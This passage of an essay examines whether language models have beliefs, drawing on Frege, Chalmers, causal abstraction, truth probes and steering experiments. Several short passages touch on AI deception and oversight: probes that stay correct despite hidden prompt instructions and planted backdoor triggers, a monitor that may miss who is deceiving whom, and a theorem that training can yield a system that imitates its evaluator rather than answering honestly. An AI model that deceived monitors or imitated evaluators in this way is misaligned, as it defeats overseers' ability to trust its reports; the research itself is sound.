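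Beaney's objection is about how to tell thoughts apart, but a different circularity matters more for language models. Frege's criterion refers to what a rational person accepts or doubts, so it can sort the contents of beliefs only once we have established that someone has beliefs. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) distinguishes what people mean when they attribute degrees of belief to a model from whether the model has any. If it has none, every such attribution is literally false, however carefully researchers worked out the number. The paper finds it somewhat plausible that models have degrees of belief but considers the evidence inconclusive. Hofweber and colleagues similarly grant that models have representations but argue that not every representation is a belief. The evening-star test can't establish that a model's representations are beliefs, because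 treating a difference between two probe scores as a difference in attitude assumes that the scores measure attitudes.

The best response is to establish first that a state functions as acceptance, because it responds to evidence, combines with other states and guides what the model says or does. Researchers can then use Frege's criterion to find out how finely the contents of that state divide. The vowel counter fails the first step, since no evidence about Venus would change its verdicts. This order also fits Frege's own practice, because he mostly used the criterion to distinguish the thoughts of people who obviously had thoughts. However, the case for belief now depends on the functional role, so the response fails if almost anything can fill that role.

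The claim that beliefs have conceptual content can also be made true by definition. Frege's 1879 definition nearly does this, because it counts as conceptual anything in a judgment that affects what follows from the judgment. Evans's requirement that a thinker be able to recombine concepts gives the claim some substance, since a state could function as acceptance of "The bakery is closed" without meeting it.

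Wu similarly recommends that claims about concepts state exactly which ability the evidence supports. In one of Wu's examples, devices have four features, each present or absent, and one of six possible rules determines which devices belong to a category. One system can be given any of the rules in words and then classify all sixteen combinations of features correctly, but it can't work out the rule from examples. Another can work out the rule from six well-chosen labelled examples and then classify the ten combinations it hasn't seen. Saying which of these things a model can do is more informative and easier to test than saying it has learned the concept, which could describe either system.

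### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) notes that Putnam's method is to relabel physical states afterwards. Consider a simple machine that passes through three states: seeing rain, believing that it is raining and fetching an umbrella. Over three seconds, a rock also passes through three slightly different physical states as its temperature changes and its molecules move. If we label the rock's states "seeing rain", "believing that it is raining" and "fetching an umbrella", in that order, the rock has gone through the same sequence as the machine. If the machine returned to its first state in the fourth second, we would label the rock's fourth state "seeing rain" as well.

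Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system implements a machine only if it would also have followed the machine's rules in other circumstances. A person leaves her umbrella at home in dry weather because she never came to believe that it was raining, but nothing about the labelled rock makes it behave differently in dry weather. Chalmers noticed that this requirement alone was too weak, because a system with little more than a clock and a dial could meet it for simple machines without inputs. He therefore also required the machine's states to have separate parts, each corresponding to its own part of the physical system and changing according to the rules.

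*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* gives a related answer in defence of its measure, which counts independent outputs. It argues that relabelling a wall's molecular states doesn't give the wall any new responses to different inputs. Language models do respond differently to different inputs, so the original rock example is a weak objection in their case. But researchers have a similar freedom in choosing labels when they match a network to an algorithm.

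### Maps that fit any network to any algorithm

The method of causal abstraction seems to satisfy Chalmers's demand. A network counts as implementing an algorithm if changing a part of the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. In one standard task, the prompt is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and the correct next word is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task records whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other person's name.

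To find that record in a network, researchers rewrite an activation using an invertible function called an alignment map. They replace one part of the rewritten activation with the same part of another sentence's rewritten activation, reverse the rewriting and let the network continue. They then count how often the network names the person that the algorithm would name after the same swap. They train the map to make the two answers match as often as possible.

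Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task, under some fairly weak assumptions. Two of these explain why the proof works. Different inputs must produce different activations, so an activation identifies the whole input. And every layer must have some activation that leads to each possible output. A complicated enough map can therefore identify the sentences, work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and supply an activation that produces this answer. (The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, and that the order of the algorithm's steps can fit the order of the network's layers.)

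Their experiments went further than the proof, which covers only networks that solve the task. A nonlinear map still gave a 100% match in untrained language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. In a 410-million-parameter model that began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, their most complex map matched almost perfectly throughout training, including before the first step. Linear maps did better as the model improved. The one exception to the success of nonlinear maps was on a separate task about whether shapes are equal, where they could not match a small network to an algorithm that copies its first input. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small, since the information seemed to be present.

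Sutter and colleagues don't discuss belief, but belief's functional role can be written as an algorithm in which evidence sets a variable to "true" or "false" and the variable affects the model's answers and advice. With an unrestricted map, researchers could probably find this variable in a network that had learned nothing. This is more worrying for a functionalist than the rock example, because the match holds even when researchers intervene.

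Being free to choose any algorithm also makes it hard to say when a network is wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network that almost implements an algorithm but gives the wrong answer for one pair of inputs. An algorithm that includes this exception would fit the network perfectly, but under that description the network never makes a mistake. We could likewise say that a model that treats "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true has a false belief, or that it accurately records the property "true, or about Sydney being the capital". To say that the model is wrong, we have to prefer the simpler description even though it fits less well. This seems reasonable, since we do the same with people, but the preference is our choice and doesn't follow from how well the description fits.

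### Restricting the map

The obvious remedy is to limit which maps researchers may use. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* includes this limit in its definition, under which a network implements an algorithm only relative to a permitted class of maps. Rotating the activations is enough to reveal the algorithm in a network trained to compare pairs of shapes. Restricting the maps to linear ones has some justification, because later layers can probably read linearly stored information easily. The paper reported in 2025 that no causal variable in a pre-trained language model was known to be stored nonlinearly. But researchers have found nonlinear storage in small networks, so a linear restriction may also exclude states that a model uses.

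Another safeguard is to test the map on cases unlike those used to train it. Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on sentences with one set of names and found a poor match when they tested it on sentences with different names. The maps had previously worked well on new sentences, so a test for belief should change the subject matter as well as the sentences. For example, a map fitted to claims about cities should also work for claims about medicine.

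Even these safeguards may not be enough. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a linear map can join two unrelated directions into something that looks like one working feature. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the model's output. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

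Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation has two entries. The first is the new neuron's, which is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. The second is −0.5 for a singular subject and 0.5 for a plural one, and the model writes "are" when it is positive and "is" otherwise. Then "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −0.5), so the model continues both with "is". Now let the map treat the sum of the two entries as a single feature. The sum is −1.5 for the man and 0.5 for the woman. To give the man's activation the woman's sum while keeping the difference between its entries fixed, we add 1 to each entry:

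(−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5).

The second entry is now positive, so the model writes "The man next to the counter are". The neuron that records the subject's sex is connected to nothing, but this output makes it look as if the model uses the subject's sex to choose the verb.

In this example, the model's ordinary output reveals the mistake, since it never writes "are" after "the woman". A mistake about a truth direction could be harder to notice. Suppose one direction in a model records whether sentences are true, but no later layer uses it, while a second direction tracks how familiar a sentence sounds and makes the model answer "true". Familiar sentences are usually true, so the model's ordinary answers would look right. A direction halfway between these two would separate true sentences from false ones, and it could well work on new subjects too, because both of its components would.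 Swapping values along it would change the model's answers, but only through the familiarity component, because no later layer uses the record of truth.

Sutter and colleagues used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, and report finding such features in pre-trained models for two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a high success rate under intervention is necessary but not sufficient. In the invented example, researchers could find the problem by changing the first entry alone, which leaves the verb as "is". Separating the components would take more work in a real model, where the directions aren't labelled, but it seems the right check for any direction that researchers want to describe as a belief.

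### Thermostats and degrees of belief-likeness

The generalized propositional attitudes that Chalmers proposes require much less than belief does, and even a thermostat plausibly has them. Anyone who relies on them to argue that a language model has beliefs in the everyday sense concedes the objection that the criterion is trivially met.

Still, a thermostat differs from a rock with labels because it can be wrong, and its errors have consequences. If someone puts its sensor near a lamp, it will register the wrong temperature and turn off the heating in a cold room. Even if nearly any system has some attitude, having one with a particular content is not trivial. Learning that a coding agent represents the bug as being in a certain file is much more useful than learning that it represents something. Chalmers defends generalized attitudes on this practical basis. Predicting a system's behaviour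 from its algorithm alone, though possible in principle, would leave out the system's reasons and miss patterns that people can understand.

Frege's criterion hardly applies to generalized attitudes, though. A thermostat that registers 60°F also registers about 15.6°C, and it can't accept one while doubting the other. If a model's states were attitudes only in the thermostat's sense, we would have no reason to expect it to distinguish the evening star from the morning star as a person does. Chalmers treats whether AI systems have genuine beliefs as a separate question. He thinks there are several notions of belief and that disputes about which is the real one are partly verbal. Even if he is right, the notions support different predictions, so researchers who use an undemanding notion should not rely on predictions that need a richer one.

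Herrmann and Levinstein allow treating belief as a matter of degree. They think attributing beliefs to language models would be unhelpful, or at least much less helpful, if no internal representation in the models satisfied their four standards. The standards are therefore not trivial in the sense that every system must meet them.

But almost everything meets a graded standard to some degree. Even the vowel counter would probably classify about half of a balanced set of true and false sentences correctly. Researchers therefore need to compare a model's scores with those of something that clearly has no beliefs, and an untrained copy of the same network is a good candidate. Suppose a search found states in a trained model that matched the role of belief in 90% of interventions. If the same search reached 85% on the untrained copy, most of the match would be due to the search. If it reached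 only 50%, training would have made a substantial difference, and it would be worth finding out what the model had learned.

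## Evidence from decoding truth out of activations

If a probe trained on statements about cities, companies and chemical elements correctly scores "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" as false, the information must have come from the language model, because none of the probe's training labels concerned animals. Decoding experiments can show that activations carry information that correlates with truth and that a fairly simple classifier can read it, but not whether the model uses that information.

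### Probes trained on labelled statements

In a 2023 experiment, Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, about half of them true, and ran them through OPT-6.7b, a language model from Meta. They trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using the activations for five subjects, and tested it on the sixth. They then repeated this with other held-out subjects and other layers.

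When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30b, they used the activation for the last word of each statement. Because information moves only from earlier words to later ones, this activation can reflect the whole sentence. On subjects outside the training set, accuracy ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 97% for capital cities. The figure for capitals is inflated, since the training set contained very similar statements about cities, and Levinstein and Herrmann kept the best of ten probes for each subject and layer. But the probes did better than guessing on every subject, so the activations evidently carried something that correlated with truth.

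The failure on negated facts, described earlier, gives a clue to what the probes were detecting. A probe that ignored the word "not" would give "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" the same score as "The earth orbits the sun". If it was right about 82% of the plain facts, it would be right about only 18% of their negations. The actual figure was 37–41%, so negation did change the scores, but far less than it should have. The probes were right about 43–56% of negated statements about companies, and 57–63% after training that included the plain versions of those statements and some negated scientific facts.

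Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. It may learn to recognise grass instead of cows, and will then call a cow on a beach a camel. More varied photographs would solve this, but Levinstein and Herrmann think truth is harder, because a probe learns to predict labels and people can only label sentences they are sure are true or false. Nobody can confidently label "France is hexagonal" or "We are morally responsible for our choices". Even the original data contained "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch", which isn't clearly true.

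This leaves many properties that fit the labels about as well as truth does. Researchers can easily exclude some, such as "true and written in the style of Wikipedia", by adding true sentences in a casual style. To exclude "accepted by the scientific community", however, they would need false sentences that scientists accept, labelled by someone who knew they were false.

### Probes trained without labels

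The method of Burns and colleagues, called contrast-consistent search, avoids labels by using pairs of sentences that can't both be true. With p⁺ as the score for a sentence and p⁻ as the score for its negation, the loss given earlier can also be written as

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

Burns and colleagues reported accuracy above 80% on many datasets, with a peak of 84.8% for the model UnifiedQA. Accuracy was only 62.1% for GPT-J, the one model they tested that has the same basic design as LLaMA and the GPT series.

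Many properties besides negation can give a low loss. Take a probe that responds only to whether a sentence is about Europe and whether it is negated. It scores "Paris is in France" 1 and the negation 0, and does the same for "Rome is in Spain". For "Lima is in Peru" and "Lima is in Chad", it scores the plain sentence 0 and the negation 1. The scores in each pair add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero for all four pairs, although the probe is right about only two. A probe that detected truth but scored true sentences 0.9 and false ones 0.1 would have a loss of 0.1² = 0.01 for each pair. Minimizing the loss would therefore favor the Europe probe.

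Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that the same holds for any yes-or-no property. If h is 1 for pairs with the property and 0 for pairs without it, a probe can give the plain sentence the score h and its negation 1 − h. The squared bracket is then h − (1 − (1 − h)) = 0. One of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the other term is zero too. They also proved that for every probe, there are others with the same loss. Swapping the scores within a pair, from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, changes neither term, and researchers could do this for any set of pairs.

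The proof shows that such probes would have the lowest possible loss, but not that training will find them. Training can find one only if the activations contain the property in a form the probe can read. Contrast-consistent search could still find truth if truth were the most prominent property separating the sentences in each pair, but in LLaMA 30b it evidently wasn't. Besides the probes that detected negation, Levinstein and Herrmann trained one at an earlier layer whose average scores were 0.39 for plain sentences and 0.60 for negated ones. Its loss was also low, at 0.013, but its accuracy was 50%, so it had found some other property. An accuracy of 50% is the minimum for this method, because training doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true" and researchers can reverse a probe that does worse.

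Even a probe that did find truth in this way wouldn't measure degrees of belief. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 1 but have a loss of 0.4² = 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the scores towards 0 or 1, however confident the model is. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest testing degrees of belief with chance set-ups. If a prompt describes an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, "The ball drawn is purple" should score 0.4. Researchers could create as many graded labels as they wanted this way, but the test would only cover what the model works out from a description.

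Burns and colleagues also found that their probes were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, which seems to suggest that the models had information that their answers didn't reflect. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tests how much of this kind of gap requires access to the activations. Before a model answers, it computes scores for "yes" and "no", and researchers can take the difference between them. If a model always scores "no" higher, but by less when the right answer is "yes", it will answer "no" to everything, yet the difference will still separate the cases. In the study, this difference ranked validity at 0.887 without any probe. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the direction the model uses for its answer separated the classes 75% as well as the best probe direction did, and in a model with 4 billion there was no detectable gap between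 the two. A probe that beats a model's answers may therefore only be correcting a badly placed threshold. To support a claim about hidden beliefs, it should also beat the difference between the scores.

### Control tasks

A probe's accuracy depends partly on the probe itself, because a powerful one might compute the answer from simpler information in the activation, or memorise which words go with which labels. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. When they tested whether activations encode parts of speech, they also gave each word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. The language model could not have learned these tags, so a probe could predict them only by memorising which tag went with which word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the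 control task.

As a control for truth probes, researchers could give each city a random label, "red" or "green", then train a probe to predict the label from sentences about the city and test it on new sentences about the same cities. Suppose (with invented figures) that a large neural-network probe gets 92% on truth and 88% on the colours, while a linear probe gets 86% and 56%. The large network is more accurate, but its selectivity (the gap between its two scores) is only 4 percentage points, compared with 30 for the linear probe, so the linear probe's result is better evidence about the model. The control wouldn't distinguish between probes if each sentence had its own random label, because no probe could then do better than 50% on new sentences.

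Testing on an unfamiliar subject provides some of the same protection, because a probe can't use memorised facts about cities to classify statements about hyenas. Neither safeguard establishes which property the probe has detected. A probe that detected whether a statement is commonly believed, rather than whether it is true, would pass both tests if the model encoded that property in its activations.

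### True, false and neither

The probes described so far have to place every sentence on a scale from false to true. A score of 0.5 could mean that the model is unsure, or that the probe can't read that activation. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that this is a mistake, because a model may have no information either way. They also question whether human labels match what a model has learned. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that had never encountered Bissau in training would have no reason to treat it as false.

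The study tested 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Its three datasets, on cities, medicines and word meanings, contain about 22,700 statements, half of them negated. Besides true and false statements, each dataset has statements about invented things that no model could have learned about, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". These are labelled "neither".

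The method trains three linear probes, which separate true, false and neither, each from the other two, and combines their results into three probabilities. Each probe receives the activations for the whole sentence instead of only the last word, and training selects the words that carry the signal. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", the words before "Latvia" don't determine whether the sentence is true, yet older probes often produced high-confidence labels at words like "the" and "of". The method also uses a separate set of labelled examples to decide how many labels to report, so that the reported set contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. When the evidence is unclear, it can report "true or neither".

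The three-way probe classified statements better than the older two-way probes and transferred better between datasets. The two-way probes often confidently classified statements about invented cities as true or false. When asked directly, the models tended to overuse one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, called too many statements false.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood as opposites. They measured the effective rank of their probes' directions, which estimates how many independent directions a set contains. If the direction for "true" were the reverse of the one for "false", the effective rank would be close to 1. It was 1.93 out of a possible 2.

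This conclusion may go further than the evidence, because the "neither" statements differ from the others in an obvious way. Suppose one entry of an activation is 1 for true statements, −1 for false ones and 0 for the rest, so that truth and falsehood are exact opposites. A second entry is 1 for familiar names and −1 for invented ones. True statements then give (1, 1), false ones (−1, 1) and invented ones (0, −1). A simple probe for "true" might point from the average of the other two classes, (−0.5, 0), to (1, 1), which gives the direction (1.5, 1). The probe for "false" would likewise give (−1.5, 1). Exact opposites have a cosine of −1, but these directions have

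(−2.25 + 1) / (2.25 + 1) ≈ −0.38.

The first two signals aren't opposite because both also point towards familiar names. The third could similarly be a response to unfamiliar names rather than a sign of suspended judgment. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation as stand-ins for what a model doesn't know. A better test would use real but obscure places, or events after the model's training ended.

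False statements may also need to be divided into those that could have been true, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", and those that could not, such as "Some bachelors are married". An exploratory study from August 2026 tested Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, on true, false, improbable, nonsensical and impossible statements about each of 15 topics. In its answers, the model called 12 of the 15 ordinary falsehoods contradictions. Yet a probe on the model's activations perfectly separated impossible statements from ordinary falsehoods on topics the probe had not been trained on.

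A truth probe on the same model correctly ranked impossible statements against true ones in 93% of pairs, but against ordinary falsehoods in only 20%, where guessing would give 50%. If both comparisons ran in the same direction, the truth probe usually placed impossible statements closer to the truths than ordinary falsehoods were. That would be strange for a measure of belief, since a rational thinker should be at least as sure that no bachelor is married as that the Eiffel Tower isn't in Rome. The impossibility probe partly overlapped with one for nonsense, so it may have responded to how odd the sentences sounded. The study covered only one small model and 15 topics, so it does little more than give a reason to include impossible statements in future tests of coherence.

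### Who stands in which relation to what

A single score for a whole sentence doesn't show whether the model has represented the sentence's parts and how they fit together. Early work on this examined what models encode about the situation a text describes. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used stories about beakers of coloured liquid, and trained probes to read each beaker's contents from the activations of BART and T5, two older language models.

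In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) decode complete propositions. They aim to recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) from "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." Simple probes first identify the names and occupations from the activations for individual words, but not who does which job. To match them, Feng and colleagues found a set of directions, which they call a binding subspace, along which the activations for "Greg" and "nurse" are similar and those for "Greg" and "physicist" are not. The method compares each name with each occupation in this subspace and pairs the most similar.

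Probes trained only on simple English templates also worked on short stories and on Spanish translations. The probes stayed correct in three situations where the models' answers did not: when the prompt contained hidden instructions, when someone had planted a trigger for bad answers during training, and when the text conflicted with gender stereotypes. In the last case, a model may be given text in which a woman holds a job and still answer as if a man did.

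This is the best decoding evidence for something like Evans's Generality Constraint, because the same reading of "nurse" can combine with any name. But the probe does the final combining, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model ever combines the pieces into a thought. The propositions also describe what the text presents as true. If Greg is a nurse in a novel, the probe should decode that he is a nurse, but it would be a mistake to infer that the model takes Greg to exist.

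The result also depends on which part of the activation researchers probe. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model, though only the first should worry a safety team. They tested a small part of the activation called the workspace, which other researchers had proposed monitoring because its contents translate easily into words. Each item in their data varied both an entity's role and its position, as in "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse was treated by the doctor", so a probe couldn't identify roles from word order alone.

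Linear probes recovered who did what to whom almost perfectly from the full activations of three models, even for pairs of entities outside the training set. They did worse from the workspace than from an equally large random set of directions. Dawlah and colleagues also planned tests with more flexible probes and different settings, to check that the poor result wasn't due to a weak probe. A monitor that read only the workspace might detect that a model's activations involved deception but fail to identify who was deceiving whom.

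The relevant directions may also move. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a subspace for such relations whose position varies between contexts, although it shifts in a regular pattern and keeps its internal structure when the text is reordered. A fixed probe could fail in a new context even though the model still represented the same relations, so failure to transfer is weaker evidence against uniformity than it first appears.

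### Whose belief a probe reads

A model that represents relations between people and facts will also represent some facts about what people believe. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, trained probes to read what characters in a story believe, and used control tasks to check that the results weren't due to chance correlations. They found that larger models and fine-tuned ones represented these beliefs better, but that the representations were sensitive to changes in the prompt.

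Calling such results "belief representations" can lead readers to confuse representing someone else's belief with holding it. A historian can represent precisely what a medieval astronomer believed about the planets without believing any of it. In the earlier example, where Anna thinks a red cup is blue, decoding "Anna believes the cup is blue" from the model's activations shows that the model represents Anna's belief. If the model has a belief of its own, that belief might be that Anna is wrong.

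A probe for the facts is easy to confuse with a probe for someone's beliefs because people are usually right. If Anna is right about the colour of the cup in 90% of the training stories, a probe that detects only her beliefs will be 90% accurate as a probe for the colour. To tell the two apart, researchers need equal numbers of stories in which Anna is right and in which she is wrong. A probe for the facts should be accurate in both kinds of story, while a probe for Anna's beliefs should give the wrong colour whenever she is wrong.

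Removing named characters like Anna from a truth dataset doesn't rule out that a probe is detecting someone's beliefs rather than truth, because every statement still has an implied author. Tracking what writers believe can help a model predict text, and Levinstein and Herrmann list "believed by person X" among the properties that a truth probe might detect. Researchers could put the same false sentence in a careless blog post and in a reliable encyclopedia, and check whether the probe's score follows the facts or the apparent author.

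### Learning the answer or learning the examiner

Research on training models to be honest has formalized the danger of learning what someone believes instead of what is true. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a capable AI system to report its beliefs accurately, including beliefs about things its developers can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) represents this problem as a causal diagram in which the developers can reward an answer only on the basis of what they can observe. The paper defines an answer as honest if it gives the value that the system considers most probable. An honest answer can therefore be false, as when a football referee trusts a mistaken linesman and calls a player offside.

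In one of their examples, engineers train a system to say whether pieces of code are correct. The engineers label every training example correctly. The system could learn to report whether the code is correct or what the engineers would say. Both policies earn the maximum reward in training, because they differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineers to notice, and the training contains no such code.

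Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator would be wrong in any situation outside training, a training method that has no preference among equally capable systems may produce one that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every system that gets the highest possible training reward will imitate the evaluator, including its mistakes.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that dishonesty may result, but not how likely it is. It assumes that the method evaluates systems only by their behaviour, and that the system performs as well as possible under every condition considered. It also assumes that developers and system divide the world into the same variables, that the system makes no mistakes about what it observes, and that every question asks for the value of one variable. Real training methods tend to favour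 some equally successful systems over others, and researchers don't know whether they favour the honest ones. Probing falls outside the theorem because it reads activations, and Friedl and colleagues mention interpretability as a possible source of better feedback.

Still, training a probe on labels leaves a similar ambiguity. If the activations encode both whether the code is correct and whether an engineer would think so, and the labels never distinguish the two, the probe can fit the labels with either. But a probe can use only what the language model has already encoded, so if the model represents correctness and not the engineers' opinions, the probe can't fit the labels by tracking those opinions. This gives simple probes an advantage over training the model itself, which could create a representation of the opinions.

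Another of their results gives some support to using true labels as a substitute for a model's beliefs. If a system is capable enough and its observations settle a question, its best guess is the correct answer, so its honest answer is also the true one. This applies best to easy facts and strong models. It doesn't help with the questions where a probe would be most useful, because people don't know the answers to those and the model may be wrong.

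### How far the readings go

For easy facts, decoding provides good evidence that models carry the information that Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy standard requires. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a probe's errors are ambiguous. Suppose a probe agrees with the labels on 90% of statements. On the other 10%, the model might have false beliefs that the probe reads correctly, or it might have true beliefs that the probe misreads.

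On uniformity, the three-way probe handled negated statements and transferred between statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, so the negation failures in LLaMA 30b now look more like a fault of the probes used on it than a limitation of all models. But Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested only simple relations between two things, in English, with "not" as the only form of negation. A truth direction that worked on those statements might fail on "Most of the medicines approved last year treat rare diseases", which involves a quantity, a date and two relations.

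The evidence for structured content is stronger, because probes give different readings when the same words play different roles, and they work on new sentences. But this is evidence of what Frege called grasping a thought, which doesn't require judging it to be true. A model also has to grasp who did what in a lie or a fairy tale. And a probe would read the same structure even from an activation that no later layer used.

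## Evidence from changing the activations

A probe can find a state that tracks truth but has no effect on what a language model writes. Similarly, a car's fuel gauge shows how much fuel is in the tank, but pushing the needle up won't make the car go further. To test whether the model uses the state, researchers change an activation partway through the computation, let the later layers run, and compare the output with what the model would otherwise have written. Making the change by adding a chosen vector is called steering.

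### Moving a score and moving an answer

In the invented example, "The morning star is a planet" had the activation (0.3, 0.5), and the probe with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5 gave it a probability of 0.40. Adding half of w gives

(0.3, 0.5) + 0.5 × (2, −1) = (1.3, 0.0).

The new score is 2 × 1.3 − 0.0 − 0.5 = 2.1, and the probability is sigmoid(2.1) ≈ 0.89.

Adding αw to any activation raises the score by α(w·w), which here is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The formula also holds for a random w or an untrained network, so this rise is not evidence about the model. Only the model's output can provide evidence, and it has to change in a way that fits the altered claim.

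Suppose that adding a steering vector changes the model's answer to "Is the morning star a planet?" from "no" to "yes". The vector might only have made "yes" more likely as an answer to any question. Researchers can check by asking, "Is it false that the morning star is a planet?" A model that now takes the claim to be true should answer "no", whereas one that is just more likely to say "yes" should say it again. They could also add the premise that planets only reflect light, then ask whether the morning star makes its own. A random vector of the same length should have none of these effects.

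Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking at performance too. If a model shifts from false beliefs to true ones, it should generally get better at its tasks. So if steering a model towards the truth changes its beliefs, the model should do better on problems that depend on the corrected claim. Making it agree more often would not produce that improvement.

### Othello boards and stored facts

In the Othello experiment, the probes were small neural networks, so there was no single direction to add to the activation. Li and colleagues instead adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe's output matched a different board position, then checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal in that position. They usually were, even in positions that no legal game could reach, so the model could not have memorised what to play there.

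Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes also worked well if they classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Adding a vector along a direction found by one of these probes was enough to change the model's moves. The earlier linear probes had done badly because they were trained to detect the wrong property, and a truth probe could fail for the same reason.

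These experiments show that a model can use an internal record of a situation, but not that it takes the record to be true. A model trained only on lists of moves never has to distinguish the actual position from one that somebody imagines or misremembers.

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to study how ordinary language models recall facts. A model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They added noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle" so that it no longer gave this answer, then copied in activations from the undisturbed run, one at a time. If copying a single activation restored "Seattle", that activation carried the information the later layers used to produce the answer. The activations that best restored the answer were in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, and in the late layers at the last token before the answer.

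Because of the middle-layer result, Meng and colleagues edited the weights there to change where the model locates the Eiffel Tower. Hase and colleagues found that edits in other layers worked about as well. The two findings are compatible, because information about a fact may pass mainly through the middle layers while an edit to an earlier layer could still change what reaches them. Tracing finds where the information passes, and editing shows only that changing particular weights is enough to change the output. Both a belief about the Space Needle and an association between its name and "Seattle" could produce these results. The failures of edited facts to carry over to other wordings are more informative about which of the two the model has.

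### Steering along truth directions

Mendozza and Søgaard tested all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards in one study. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream and on single attention heads. The residual stream is the running activation that each layer reads and adds to. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head makes its own contribution to the residual stream.

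Large models did well on accuracy. Steering them along the probes' directions reliably changed their behavior, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as evidence of use. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across subjects, as uniformity requires. Coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for single attention heads.

Changing the activations shows that directions that separate true from false sentences also affect the model's behaviour, which is the main question decoding leaves open. But such a direction might combine one component that tracks truth with a different one that changes the output, or the change might just make the model more likely to say "true" whatever the sentence.

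Mendozza and Søgaard measured coherence using calibrated probes and tests across datasets. Calibration lets researchers read a probe's scores as probabilities, but it doesn't make the scores coherent. Suppose a probe scores four pairs of a sentence and its negation. In two pairs, it gives the true sentence 0.75 and the false one 0.25. In the third it gives both sentences 0.75, and in the fourth it gives both 0.25. The probe is perfectly calibrated, because three of the four sentences scored 0.75 are true, as is one of the four scored 0.25. Yet in half of the pairs the scores don't add up to 1.

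Mendozza and Søgaard suggest that moderate coherence is enough for minimal functionalism. Perfect coherence can't be necessary, because people have beliefs without it. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most participants thought a woman called Linda was more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. But some coherence is necessary if beliefs are to guide action, as Stalnaker's definition requires. If a model gives a probability of 0.75 to both "The bridge is open" and "The bridge is closed", no choice of route fits both. Lapses over simple negations that bear on the same decision would matter much more than lapses over complicated combinations of claims, and an overall verdict of "moderate" doesn't distinguish them.

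Stalnaker's definition also mentions desires, which none of the four standards tests, so the study supports only part of the minimal role. Even filling the whole role would be a weak requirement for belief. Mendozza and Søgaard seem right to limit their conclusion to frameworks of this kind, but their conclusion gives little support to calling the states beliefs in the everyday sense.

Yang (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, found a more specific change in behaviour by studying when models take back an answer they have just given. Models retracted an answer only when their internal state marked it as incorrect, and steering that state changed how often they retracted. Steering towards "incorrect" also made a model more likely to try to verify the answer. Someone who doubts an answer would check it, and it isn't obvious why a vector that merely made the word "false" more likely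 would have this effect. But the vector might instead start a correction, which could produce checking without doubt. The state often didn't match what the model said when asked about the same fact separately, so if it is an attitude at all, it looks more like a judgment made while answering than a standing belief.

### Competing answers

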